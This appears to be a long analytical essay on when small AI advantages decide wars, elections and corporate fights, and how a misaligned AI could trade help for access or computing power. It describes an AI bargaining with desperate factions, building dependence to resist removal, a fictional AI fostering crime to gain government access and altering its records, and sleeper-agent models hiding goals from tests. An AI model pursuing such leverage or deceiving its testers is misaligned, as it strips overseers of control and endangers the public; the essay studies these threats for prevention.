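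These games are not a forecast, because the designers chose the scenarios and "most runs" reflects their choices as well as the balance of forces. If the United States had stayed out in all 24 runs, China would presumably have won nearly all of them. The games can show which changes reverse the result, and the important ones are large. Three of the four depend on decisions by governments or soldiers, and the fourth, the stock of missiles, is a matter of equipment.

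A small gain in missile accuracy might add little to a defense against invasion. Suppose China has 100 landing ships that each make one crossing a day, and the defenders sink 10% of the remaining ships every day. The ships deliver 100 loads on the first day, 90 on the second, 81 on the third, and about 1,000 in all. If AI makes the defenders' missiles 10% more effective, they sink 11% a day and the total falls to about 909 loads. That decides the invasion only if the army ashore needs between 909 and 1,000 loads to win. If it needs 500 or 3,000, the extra accuracy changes how long the fighting lasts and how many people die.

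An AI might have more effect by influencing people's decisions than by helping with missiles. A campaign that convinced Taiwanese soldiers that the Americans were not coming, or Japan's government that neutrality was safe, would affect conditions that reversed the result in the war games. It is unknown whether an AI could do this against governments that expect such campaigns, and the games provide little evidence because their designers set those decisions in advance.

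The games also stop after a few weeks, so they can only suggest who would win the first battle. The CSIS report warns that the United States might win and still suffer more in the long run than China, and Task & Purpose points out that American losses could give China a better chance if it tried again. A small advantage that saves Taiwan in the first month may not decide who controls it ten years later.

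### What nuclear weapons leave to be won

Both sides in a war over Taiwan would have nuclear weapons. When the same researchers later ran games that allowed players to use them, the players representing China felt the most pressure to do so when the invasion was failing. CSIS also ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade of the island. Its report *Lights Out?* concludes that even a blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain and could lead to a large-scale war.

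Against a nuclear power, a battlefield advantage can only win things that the loser would rather give up than risk a nuclear war over. An army that is slightly better at finding tanks might take or hold an island. It could not march on Beijing or Moscow, because a government facing destruction has little to lose by launching its nuclear weapons. This limit didn't exist in 1940, when France had no nuclear weapons to deter Germany from conquering it.

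An attacker could lift the cap only by destroying the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used, and small improvements in its ability to do this would help very little. Suppose a country keeps 100 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
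|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising an attacker's chance of destroying each enemy warhead from 90% to 99% is a 10% improvement, but the attacker would still probably lose a city. If each of 600 warheads, roughly the American estimate of China's arsenal in 2024, had a 99% chance of being destroyed, six would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be only about 1 in 400. Nobody could test the 99% figure in advance, and leaders who doubted it would be even less inclined to attack.

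The calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but an attack on something they all share, such as the network that carries launch orders, could disable many at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several other ways advanced AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, including sensors that reveal submarines, a method of tracking every mobile launcher and a much better missile defence. It calls an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact *subnuclear dominance*, and one that would put every rival at one state's mercy a *strategic monopoly*. Subnuclear dominance would still be an enormous advantage. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure and a new generation of drones.

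For AI to decide a war between great powers, one side would need a huge lead, far beyond the narrow edge that might tip an election. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. This oversimplifies, because Cortés also needed tens of thousands of local allies.

### Would rivals let a leader keep its lead?

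Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would be allowed to reach a strategic monopoly. A state that raced for one might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and threaten its rivals' survival. Either way, rivals would have reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt the model's training, attack the data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. This threat would deter any state from openly seeking a monopoly.

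They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Britain's codebreaking advantage lasted for years because the enemy didn't know about it. If rivals watch each other's data centres closely, a state that pulls ahead in AI may lose its lead to sabotage before it can use it in a war. A lead too small to alarm anybody might survive, but it wouldn't win much.

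Critics replied soon after the paper came out, among them the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. One objection is that nobody can say exactly what should trigger sabotage, because AI progress, unlike a nuclear attack, is gradual, and a company can make an important discovery without building anything a satellite could see. A second is that sabotage may gain the attacker only a few months, since a developer can copy a trained model, spread its work over many sites or move it underground. The most serious objection is that the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mutual assured destruction requires a state to strike back after an attack, but this scheme requires it to strike first at a rival that has not yet attacked anyone, and the rival may answer with missiles.

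Supporters can reasonably reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not a paper names it, so it is better to agree on rules beforehand. In Goldstein's more general account of the problem, a side whose power is growing fast cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can. Leaders who believe that a lead in AI will decide the next war may therefore start one, even if the lead would not have been decisive.

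## Which corporate battles turn on small advantages?

Companies fight one another far more often than great powers do, and they leave better records. Stock exchanges log every order, and large American companies publish exact counts of their shareholders' votes. A small advantage matters most in business contests where a narrow winner takes the whole prize, and much less in those where the runner-up does nearly as well.

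### Races that last a few microseconds

Trading firms with very fast computers compete in the most extreme of these contests. Suppose good news raises the price of a futures contract that tracks London's largest companies. For an instant, some offers to sell those companies' shares on the London Stock Exchange are still at the old, lower price. Several firms' computers rush to buy at that price, while the firms that made the offers rush to cancel them. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so the first buyer gets the shares and one a few millionths of a second behind gets nothing.

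Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using the London exchange's own message records for 43 trading days in 2015. The records include failed attempts, which ordinary market data leave out, so they show the losers as well as the winners. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had about one race a minute, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, in which time light travels at most three kilometres.

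The average race between trading firms was worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a share's price can change. Researchers estimate that these races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses.

If strength means speed, this is a contest with a very high m. A firm that was reliably ten microseconds ahead of its rivals would win most of its races. But the same six firms account for most of the winners and most of the losers, which suggests that none of them keeps such a lead for long. Each has to keep spending just to stay level. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) tracked the price gaps that open between two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The typical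 gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, so firms needed faster computers to profit from it, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

The exchange's rules create this kind of contest, and different rules could end it. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them in a single auction. A ten-microsecond lead would then be worth almost nothing, and the firm offering the best price would win.

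Today's chatbots are far too slow to compete in these races, though an AI might help a firm design faster chips or write faster programs. The firm would probably pay well for that, but the prize in each race is only a very small amount of money.

### First to file and first to sell

Patent law also awards the whole patent to whoever is first. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed an application for a telephone patent, and a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar invention the same day. Bell got the patent, and historians still argue about which papers arrived first.

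American rules on generic drugs once produced a race that was almost as tight. The first company to challenge the patent on a brand-name drug can win 180 days in which the Food and Drug Administration approves no other challenger's copy. Companies sent people to camp outside the agency's offices to file first. In 2003 the agency decided that all companies that applied on the first day would share the 180 days, so arriving an hour earlier no longer mattered.

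Outside such rules, the second to finish often does quite well. *Scooped!*, by Hill and Stein, studies teams of biologists who were working out the structure of the same protein without knowing they were competing. Teams deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so the records show who finished first and who was close behind. The losers were 2.5% less likely to publish and received about 20% fewer citations. If a team that won by a few weeks received 100 citations, the loser received about 80, or 44% of the pair's total.

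Being first to sell a product may be worth even less. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced 500 brands in 50 kinds of product. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was about 10%. The companies that led each market early in its growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and they failed much less often. Earlier studies had found a larger reward for pioneers, partly because they surveyed only companies that were still in business. Late entrants sometimes succeed with drugs too. Lipitor was the fifth drug of its type on the American market, arriving ten years after the first, and it became the best-selling drug in the world.

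These studies fit a simple account in which a small lead in time wins everything only where a rule gives everything to whoever is first. But neither study measures patents directly, which is harder because a company that loses a patent race may drop the project and leave no record of how close it came. A lead over the second company may also matter more in markets where customers want the product everyone else uses, such as messaging apps.

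### How long an AI developer stays ahead

Developers of AI models are in a product race too, and the lead changes hands often. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one index of how capable each model is. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and topped the index for 352 days. From then until June 2026, 17 other models took the top place. Their median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

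The leading model can change without the leading company changing. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model that had led for 96 days, so the company stayed in front for more than six months. Other changes in the lead are too small to be sure of. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, making it the first Anthropic model to lead since 2024. In Epoch AI's table for its July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. Either model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 158 to 169, so nobody could say which was better. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and it accepts that some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear increases.

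A faction with the best model would have a short lead over a rival with the next best, and a longer one over a rival that used only free models. Since January 2026, models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A seven-week lead is enough for the last stretch of an election campaign, but even four months is too short to equip an army.

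The lead might last much longer if a developer's own model did much of the work of building the next one. AI already appears to speed up this work. Epoch AI reports that on about 2% of working days in the spring of 2025, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would have taken very high effort. A year later, the share was about 8%. We can infer little about the race from this, though, because OpenAI's rivals have coding tools as well.

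Whether such help could settle the race depends on how much it speeds up the leader's research and how quickly rivals catch up. Suppose a developer is seven weeks ahead of a rival, and its new model makes its research 10% faster until the rival has an equally good model seven weeks later. The leader does 7.7 weeks' worth of work in that time, so its lead grows to 7.7 weeks. If the same thing happens with every new model, the lead takes about seven models to double. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, the lead would double each time and reach 56 weeks after three models.

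Rivals also learn from the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers and studying what its products can do. Suppose this closes a fifth of the gap with each new model. A model that speeds up research by 10% is then too weak to preserve the lead, which shrinks by about 12% each time. If the model doubles the speed of research, the lead still grows by 60% each time.

The record up to mid-2026 looks more like the first case, since no lead after GPT-4's lasted 100 days. But Epoch AI dates each model from its public release, and a developer can use a model internally for months before that, so the leads that matter for research may be longer than the index suggests. However, researchers have to test their ideas on expensive computers, so a model that produced ideas twice as fast would not double the speed of research if experiments were already waiting in a queue.

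### The Procter & Gamble vote

A proxy fight is like an election in which an investor who wants a board seat campaigns against the company's nominees, and shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own. In 2017 Nelson Peltz, whose fund Trian had invested more than $3 billion in Procter & Gamble, ran for the company's board. Twelve candidates competed for eleven seats. Ten of them drew votes from both camps, so the real contest was between Peltz and Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico.

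Activist investor Nelson Peltz's 2017 bid for a seat on Procter & Gamble's board took three counts to settle. The table gives the figures from Procter & Gamble's *Form 8-K* (2017), Fox Business' *Activist Peltz narrowly wins P&G board seat, new count shows*, and the final result in Procter & Gamble's *Form 8-K/A* (2017).

| Count | Zedillo | Peltz | Leader and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, company's estimate | 979,150,492 | 972,999,075 | Zedillo by 6,151,417 |
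| November, independent inspector | 971,910,871 | 971,953,651 | Peltz by 42,780 |
| December, certified | 973,264,684 | 972,766,372 | Zedillo by 498,312 |

The company declared victory after the first count, but that count relied on half a dozen estimates of votes the company had not seen (Fortune, 2017). Both sides then examined disputed ballots in a process that insiders call "the snake pit". The review was meant to settle a gap of 42,780 votes, and between the second count and the third it added about 1.35 million votes to Zedillo's total and about 0.81 million to Peltz's.

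Small investors owned about 40% of the company, compared with an average of 12% for large American companies, and many held shares in their own names. Their votes went only to the side they supported, so each camp had to guess how many the other had. Peltz told Fortune that his advisers had him ahead by 175 million votes on the morning of the meeting.

The final gap was 0.025% of the votes, about a tenth of the gap in Peru's 2026 presidential election. The owners of 249,157 shares could have reversed the result by switching their votes. Fox Business puts the number of shareholders at 2.5 million, so the average small investor owned about 400 shares, and around 600 such investors could have reversed the result.

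In a company fight, unlike an election, anyone can also legally acquire more votes by buying shares. Another half a million shares would have cost Peltz about $45 million, much less than the two sides together spent on the campaign. But only people who owned shares on 11 August could vote at the October meeting, and in August nobody knew that half a million shares would matter.

Peltz got his seat anyway. In December the company enlarged its board to thirteen and gave him a place from 1 March 2018, citing the close result and the number of shareholders who had voted for him. The two sides had spent more than an estimated $100 million, according to Fortune's *P&G Appoints Activist Investor Nelson Peltz to Board Following Proxy Battle* (2017). As part of the agreement, Peltz accepted that the company would not be inclined to take on excessive debt, cut research, break itself up or leave Cincinnati.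 Help that only brought him close to winning the vote would therefore have been enough to get him the seat. He did much worse at Disney in 2024, where he received about 31% of the votes and no seat.

### Why management wins the closest votes

Most shareholder votes are about proposals rather than people, and most are lopsided. *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (Listokin 2007) examined nearly 13,000 votes on proposals that American companies' managers put to shareholders between 1997 and 2004. The average proposal received about 83% support, and nearly all of the few close votes were about stock options for executives and directors.

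Management won most of those close votes. Where a simple majority of votes cast was enough, it won 47 times with between 50% and 51% and lost only five times with between 49% and 50%. Within three percentage points of the 50% threshold, it won 100 votes and lost 15. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a billion times.

Managers should win most votes because they choose which proposals to make. Listokin argues that this can't explain the sudden jump at 50%, because they commit to proposals weeks before the vote and can't predict the result to within a point. During voting, they see a running count, which opponents of a proposal usually don't. They can also spend the company's money on a last round of phone calls, or postpone a vote that is going badly. Listokin suspected that some officials also applied the rules on faulty ballots unevenly, but he had no direct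 evidence.

Later studies found the same pattern. In *Management (of) Proposals*, Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022) found about 3.5 narrow wins for every narrow defeat among 26,981 management proposals from 2003 to 2015. They estimate that management turned about 65% of the proposals heading for a narrow defeat into wins. For example, Jarden Corporation held its annual meeting on 28 May 2009 but postponed the vote on a new pay plan until 4 June, when the plan passed by less than 0.3%. The jump from narrow defeats to narrow wins was about twice as large at meetings where shareholders had voted on whether to allow a postponement.

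Researchers used to treat close shareholder votes as natural experiments. Cuñat and Gine, in *The Vote Is Cast*, called a vote near the line "akin to a random outcome" and used such votes to measure how changes in a company's rules affect its share price. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, concluded that researchers can't routinely treat close votes as random. They found that management wins too many of them for the outcomes to be random, both on shareholder proposals and in director elections.

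A vote can end in a narrow win even when the result was never in much doubt. Suppose a pay plan has 48% support the day before the meeting. Managers see the running count, phone some large shareholders who haven't voted yet, and stop when the plan reaches 50.4%. The margin is less than half a point, but if an AI had helped the opponents win over another one percent, the managers would have made more calls or postponed the meeting for a week. The margin depends on where the managers stopped, so an outsider can learn little from it about how much more they could have done.

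Managers' control of the vote is not perfect. If they knew the exact count and could always find more votes, they would nearly always stop just above 50%, but Listokin found more wins by a few points than by less than one point. In the Procter & Gamble fight, both sides were campaigning hard and neither had a full count, so the tiny margin is probably a fair measure of how close the vote was.

An AI might help most in an ordinary shareholder vote by counting the votes already cast and predicting how the remaining shareholders will vote. The company's opponents would then know when to make their own last calls to shareholders. They would still have less money than the company and could not postpone the meeting.

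### What a corporate win is worth to an AI

A win in business usually gives an AI less than a win in politics or war. Peltz's seat made him one of thirteen directors, and he still had to persuade the others. A company cannot pass laws, collect taxes or send soldiers, and a government can fine it, break it up or close it. An executive who loses a proxy fight normally loses a job, while a defeated rebel may lose his life, so the executive has less reason to give an AI dangerous kinds of access in return for help.

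But companies grant access much more easily. An ordinary contract can give software access to a company's accounts and customer records and permission to spend its money, and the company need not explain this to voters or allies. There are also far more companies than factions in civil wars, so an AI that received a little from each might do better than one that waited for a war. Business money can also reach politics. Two sides spent $100 million or more on one board seat, which was over half of what campaigns and their allies spent on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms.

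Companies that build AI, or own the data centres that run it, already hold the computing power that the AI in the opening scenario asks for. The developer also decides whether to retrain a model, shut it down or let it work unsupervised. A misaligned AI would therefore have more to gain from influencing who runs its developer than from helping a candidate into the senate. It would also already be in use inside the company, as a tool for both sides.

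One such fight took place at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other two directors were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so any one of the four could have prevented the dismissal by refusing. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it, and Altman returned to his job less than a week after his dismissal.

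An adviser who could sway one director would have decided the vote, but the result did not last. As in a coup, the outcome depended on whether people lower down would go along. The directors had the legal power, but the staff could make the company worthless by leaving. If AI systems had been doing most of the staff's work, that threat would have mattered much less, and four votes might have been enough.

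## Must an AI be able to settle the outcome, or is being useful enough?

An adviser to one of OpenAI's directors could have gained something from the board fight without changing any votes. People decide what to offer for help before they know the result, so the offer depends on how much they expect the help to improve their chances. An AI that improves someone's chances only slightly can still ask for something in return.

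Let V be what a faction gains by winning instead of losing. Its win probability is p if it takes the AI's help and q if it refuses. If it pays a price c for the help, it can expect pV − c. If it refuses, it can expect qV. Taking the help pays only as long as the first amount is larger, so the most the faction should pay is

c = (p − q)V

The table shows this calculation for a prize worth 100 and an AI that adds five percentage points to the chances of whichever side it helps. The last two rows also include a second AI, which adds four points.

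| If the faction refuses the AI | Chance with its help | Chance after refusing | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI helps nobody | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| The AI helps the rival | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| The faction uses the second AI, and the first helps nobody | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| The faction uses the second AI, and the rival gets the first | 51% | 49% | 2 |

The help is equally good in every row, but its price changes because the faction's alternatives change. In the last row, each side ends up with one of the two systems, so the faction has 51% if it holds the better one and 49% if its rival does.

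These figures assume that the faction knows the odds, believes the AI's offers and threats, and pays whether it wins or loses. The first two rows also assume nobody else can supply similar help. If the faction paid only after winning, it could promise about 9 instead of 5, because it would have to pay in only 55 cases out of 100. But a faction that has won may no longer need the AI and can break its promise, so an AI would do better to ask for access or computing power at the start.

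The formula gives an upper limit, and it measures the downside as the faction's leaders see it. Letting a misaligned AI run a supply network without supervision could be extremely dangerous, but a general who mistakes the system for an ordinary planning tool will see no downside and will agree for a gain of half a point. The AI then doesn't need to be anywhere near decisive, or even to bargain.

### Selling to one side, or staying out for a fee

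Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) worked out a general version of the second row in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, for a sale where each buyer cares who else might get the goods. The seller can charge a buyer for its own gain plus the most it would lose if a rival got the goods instead. Here the faction gains 5 from having the AI and would lose 5 if its rival had it, so the seller can charge it 10.

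If both factions bid, the price can reach that ceiling. The faction that hires the AI then has a 55% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and has paid 10, so it can expect 45. Its rival can also expect 45. Each could have expected 50 if neither had hired the AI. They could agree not to hire it, but either could gain by breaking the agreement and hiring it for a little under 5, so they would need a way to detect violations.

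The AI can also earn money by helping neither faction. In the example, it could collect 5 from each for staying out, or 10 in all, which is as much as it would get from helping one of them. Staying out earns more if the help would hurt the loser more than it benefits the winner, perhaps because it would make a war more destructive. If the winner would gain 5 and the loser would lose 8, the AI could get 13 by helping one side, or 16 by collecting 8 from each for staying out.

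Jehiel and colleagues had Ukraine in mind. It inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither Russia nor the United States wanted them, but both feared that they might end up elsewhere. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received about $900 million from the United States in 1994. Russia is thought to have cancelled Ukrainian debts of about the same size. Ukraine held no auction, so the example fits only loosely, but it did get paid by countries that had no use for its weapons.

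With more than two factions, some may do best by staying away from the seller, as Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) showed in *Strategic nonparticipation*. For example, a small faction that fears the same rival as a larger one could leave the larger one to pay.

An AI would find it harder than Ukraine to make such a deal believable. The model assumes a single item that only one buyer can have, and a seller who is bound by the terms it announces. An AI can run as many copies, so a faction that has paid 10 for exclusive help may find that its rival has the same system, and would then get no net advantage for its money. Leaders who expect this will offer less, but they may still pay something, because going without the AI while the rival has it would be worse.

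### Payment comes before proof

If an AI adds one percentage point to one side's chance of winning in each of 200 contests, it changes about two results, and nobody can say which two. Each of the 200 factions it helps still has reason to pay up to 1% of the value of its prize, and if they all paid that much, the AI would collect the value of two prizes. So its leverage doesn't depend on anyone showing that it decided a contest.

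Even the overall record would not reveal the AI's effect. If all 200 contests were evenly matched, the helped sides would win about 102 instead of 100, but chance often shifts a total of that size by seven either way. Telling 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 evenly matched contests, and nobody has a record of that many comparable wars or coups.

Leaders therefore have to estimate the benefit from something other than wins, such as how quickly the AI plans a convoy or how far a chatbot moves opinions in an experiment. Even good measurements of this kind can be a poor guide to the odds of winning, so the benefit is easy to exaggerate. A leader might make concessions to an AI that adds nothing, believing it adds five points, or refuse them to an AI that does add five points because they don't believe it.

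### Do factions know how close they are?

Factions often have a poor idea of their chances. In 2012 the political scientists Ryan Enos and Eitan Hersh surveyed almost 4,000 people working on Democratic campaigns in the United States and asked them to predict the vote in their own race. In 127 races below the presidential level, 93% of the campaigns challenging an incumbent overestimated their share of the vote, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Most of them expected to win and then lost. Incumbents' campaigns made better predictions. No campaign in the survey won after expecting to lose. The survey was anonymous, so the workers had no obvious reason to overstate their confidence.

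Better data may not fix this. Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate that year, had internal polls suggesting he would lose, yet some of his staff took hope from the mood at his rallies. Enos and Hersh later wrote that losing campaigns are surprised whatever their polls showed.

Some overconfident factions undervalue help. Help that raises a level side's chance of winning from 50% to 55% is worth 5% of the prize. The same boost in odds would raise an 80% chance only to 83%, so a level side that wrongly believes it has an 80% chance will offer at most 3% of the prize for that help. If it believes it has a 95% chance, it will offer less than 1%.

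Overconfidence can make a faction offer too little for help if the race is level and it thinks it is winning easily, or too much if it is losing badly and thinks the race is level. The challengers in the survey were often well behind but thought they were level or ahead. If a campaign has a 10% chance, help that would add five points in a level race raises its chance to only 12%. Staff who believe the race is level will value that help at five points instead of two. Modest errors make little difference. If both sides in a level contest believe they have a 70% chance, each will still offer 4% of the prize.

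Voters seem to make a different mistake, which is to overestimate the chance of a very close result. *One in a Million* describes field experiments around the 2010 and 2014 elections for governor, in which people saw polls showing either a close race or a clear lead. They adjusted their views to the polls but still consistently overestimated that chance. This didn't affect whether they voted. It might matter if donors make the same mistake, since they would then pay for help in races where their candidate has almost no chance or hardly needs it.

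Overconfidence is common in war too. Goldstein gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the US-backed invasion of Cuba by exiles in 1961, which collapsed within days. Before a war like that, the attackers would not have thought they needed much help, and an AI might have found it easier to make a deal with them a few days later.

Fear, by contrast, makes help more valuable. A ruler who expects execution if he loses places a much higher value on winning (V) than a politician who expects to go back to practising law. Suppose the ruler has a 5% chance of surviving and the help raises it to 6%. If he values survival ten times as highly as the politician values office, that one point should be worth about twice as much to him as five points in a level race would be to the politician. He may also be careless about what he gives away, because he thinks he will probably be dead before a concession that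 causes trouble in five years can affect him.

Whether the ruler gives up too much depends on whose interests we consider. The deal may make sense for him, but he hands over the state's records, its networks and perhaps its weapons, and the people who will suffer if the AI turns out to be misaligned have no say. He is also less likely than a secure ruler to test the AI's claims, because he lacks the time and has few other offers.

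In the fictional scenario in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the misaligned AI Agent-4 strengthens hacking groups, terrorists and criminal gangs rather than waiting for leaders to become desperate. This makes governments more willing to let it into their police work and cyber defences. Crime falls sharply, so the bargain appears to governments to be working.

### Influence through dependence

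An AI that is useful but can't settle the outcome can also gain influence when one side comes to depend on it, even in a lopsided contest. A government with a 99% chance of crushing a rebellion can barely improve its odds. It may still use an AI to plan supply convoys, sort intercepted calls and pass on orders, because that saves money and staff. After a year, the officers who used to do this work have moved to other jobs and the army's procedures depend on the AI. The AI now has access to the army's communications, and removing it would be expensive.

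Dependence on an AI raises the price it can ask by lowering q, the faction's odds of winning without it. Suppose a faction has a 55% chance with its present system. A replacement would give it 48% while the staff learned to use it and 54% after a few months of practice. If the decisive battle is a year away, the present system is worth at most 1% of the prize plus the cost of switching, but if the battle is next week, it is worth 7%. The AI could then ask for much more than it could have when the faction first chose it.

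The best-documented example of an AI being hard to remove comes from the US Defense Department. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces used against Iran in 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using the company's products.

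Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. In March, users warned that the change could take 18 months (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*, 2026). Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One contractor said that IT staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI.

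In late August the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that it had removed more than 90% of Anthropic's software. He said the work was gradual because the tools sat inside complex systems that had to keep running, according to *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена* (2026). In October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using the company's tools. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that it had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play".

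The removal took seven to eight months, longer than the order allowed but less than half as long as the users had feared. It happened during a war in which the United States was far stronger than its enemy. A government in a close war might not have risked it.

This was a dispute between a company and its customer, not a case of an AI seeking leverage. It shows that a useful system can be hard to remove, but that dependence doesn't guarantee concessions. The department relied on Claude but still did not accept two restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep. It objected to a supplier having a say, and declared that no vendor would "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the department's decision to exclude the company, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, although a judge in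 California had sided with Anthropic in a related case a month earlier.

Anthropic made its demands openly, and the department could see what it was refusing. A misaligned AI that wanted access for its own purposes would have no reason to state demands. It could do its job well and accept each new task. Goldstein expects many people to assume AIs can never be more than docile servants, and not to consider bargaining with them. People who think this way would see each extension of access as a technical decision.

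Giving an AI some kinds of access also makes it harder to refuse later. Goldstein discusses bargains that shift power, such as those over whether an AI may improve itself or whether people can switch it off. He sees no obvious compromise on these, because even a limited right to improve itself would make the AI somewhat stronger in the next negotiation. The footholds that native leaders granted to European powers likewise made those powers harder to refuse.

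### Trusting the AI that wins power for you

Plotters who use AI to seize power are extremely dependent on it. As a reader of Forethought's report on coups argued, they have to trust it and can't easily use other people to check it. If it is misaligned, they have already given it the access it needs and removed the people most likely to stop it.

The same reader argued that if the AI could have kept power but handed it to the coup's leader, it was probably doing what its users wanted, so a later AI takeover should be less likely. Someone else in the online discussion objected that a misaligned AI might still find the leader useful. It could gather strength while leaving him in office, perhaps because other governments would rather deal with a human, and he would believe he was in charge. The leader's survival in office is therefore only weak evidence against a later takeover, since an AI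 that will take over later could behave identically in the first year to one that never will.

The argument is strongest when AI does nearly all the work. A plotter who still needs colonels has people around him who can notice when orders don't match what he said, and who would not want to serve a machine. The argument also applies mainly to illegitimate seizures of power. A government fighting a rebellion or a party fighting an election can employ thousands of people to check its systems without giving away a secret.

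Rival suppliers are one protection. A second system cuts the price a faction should pay from 5 to 1 in the table, and the Defense Department was able to drop Claude partly because it had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was already putting versions of other leading models adapted for military use into service. The Agent-4 scenario uses the same idea. The United States reserves 15% of its AI computing power for countries that agree to inspections of their data centres, and lets them use its own best model. Many accept, but more than a dozen refuse because they would still depend on Washington.

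Competition between suppliers works best against an AI that openly asks for something. It does little about hidden aims, because a faction that switches suppliers may exchange one system it can't fully check for another. It also doesn't help much in a contest that is over before anyone can switch. A coup lasts days, and even the Defense Department needed months to switch.

A faction could instead use an AI that is loyal to it and wants nothing for itself. This would solve the problem if the faction could be sure the AI was loyal, but one that was only pretending would pass many of the same tests. Forethought points to experimental models, known as sleeper agents, that hide a goal until they can act on it. In the Agent-4 scenario, loyal systems have one advantage because they have nothing to conceal and so can't be caught in a lie. Even there, a test in which two AIs examine each other is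 inconclusive, because the misaligned one has altered its own records. A loyal AI that waits for permission and obeys the law may also be slower than one that does neither, so leaders who are losing may not choose it.

The third protection is for people to check what the AI does, limit what it can reach and keep the ability to work without it. The faction gives up some speed or skill in return. If these checks reduce the AI's help from five points to four, the faction's expected winnings in a level contest fall by 1% of the prize. A side that is almost certain to win would still spend time and salaries on the checks, but its odds would barely change. Checks therefore reduce a faction's chances least in lopsided contests and are hardest to keep up in close ones, where the leaders are also most frightened. A frightened leader may still prefer to keep them, since an AI that fails or changes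 sides in the middle of a battle could lower the faction's chances by far more than one point.

### Choosing which contests to enter

An AI that could choose which contests to help in would change more results than one whose contests were chosen by a faction. Suppose there are 200 contests, of which 20 are level and 180 give the weaker side a 2% chance of winning, and the AI can help in only 20. If it picks 20 at random and helps the weaker side in the lopsided ones, it changes about one result for every five or six times the whole exercise is repeated. If it picks the 20 level contests, it changes one result on average each time.

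An AI that mainly wants access would instead look for factions that control something valuable, have no other supplier and are afraid of losing, whether or not the contest is close. A president who wrongly believes he is about to fall would be a better customer than a rebel who has an even chance of winning but owns only rifles. Agent-4 makes its offer to governments partly because they have most of the computing power.

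An AI's choice of contest is limited most obviously by its information. The last polls before Brazil's 2026 runoff wrongly suggested a near tie, and an AI that picked that race for its closeness would have had no effect on who won. Private data would improve its choices but would not tell it what a wavering colonel will do. Close contests also attract more help from others, so one more adviser adds less there than in a neglected race.

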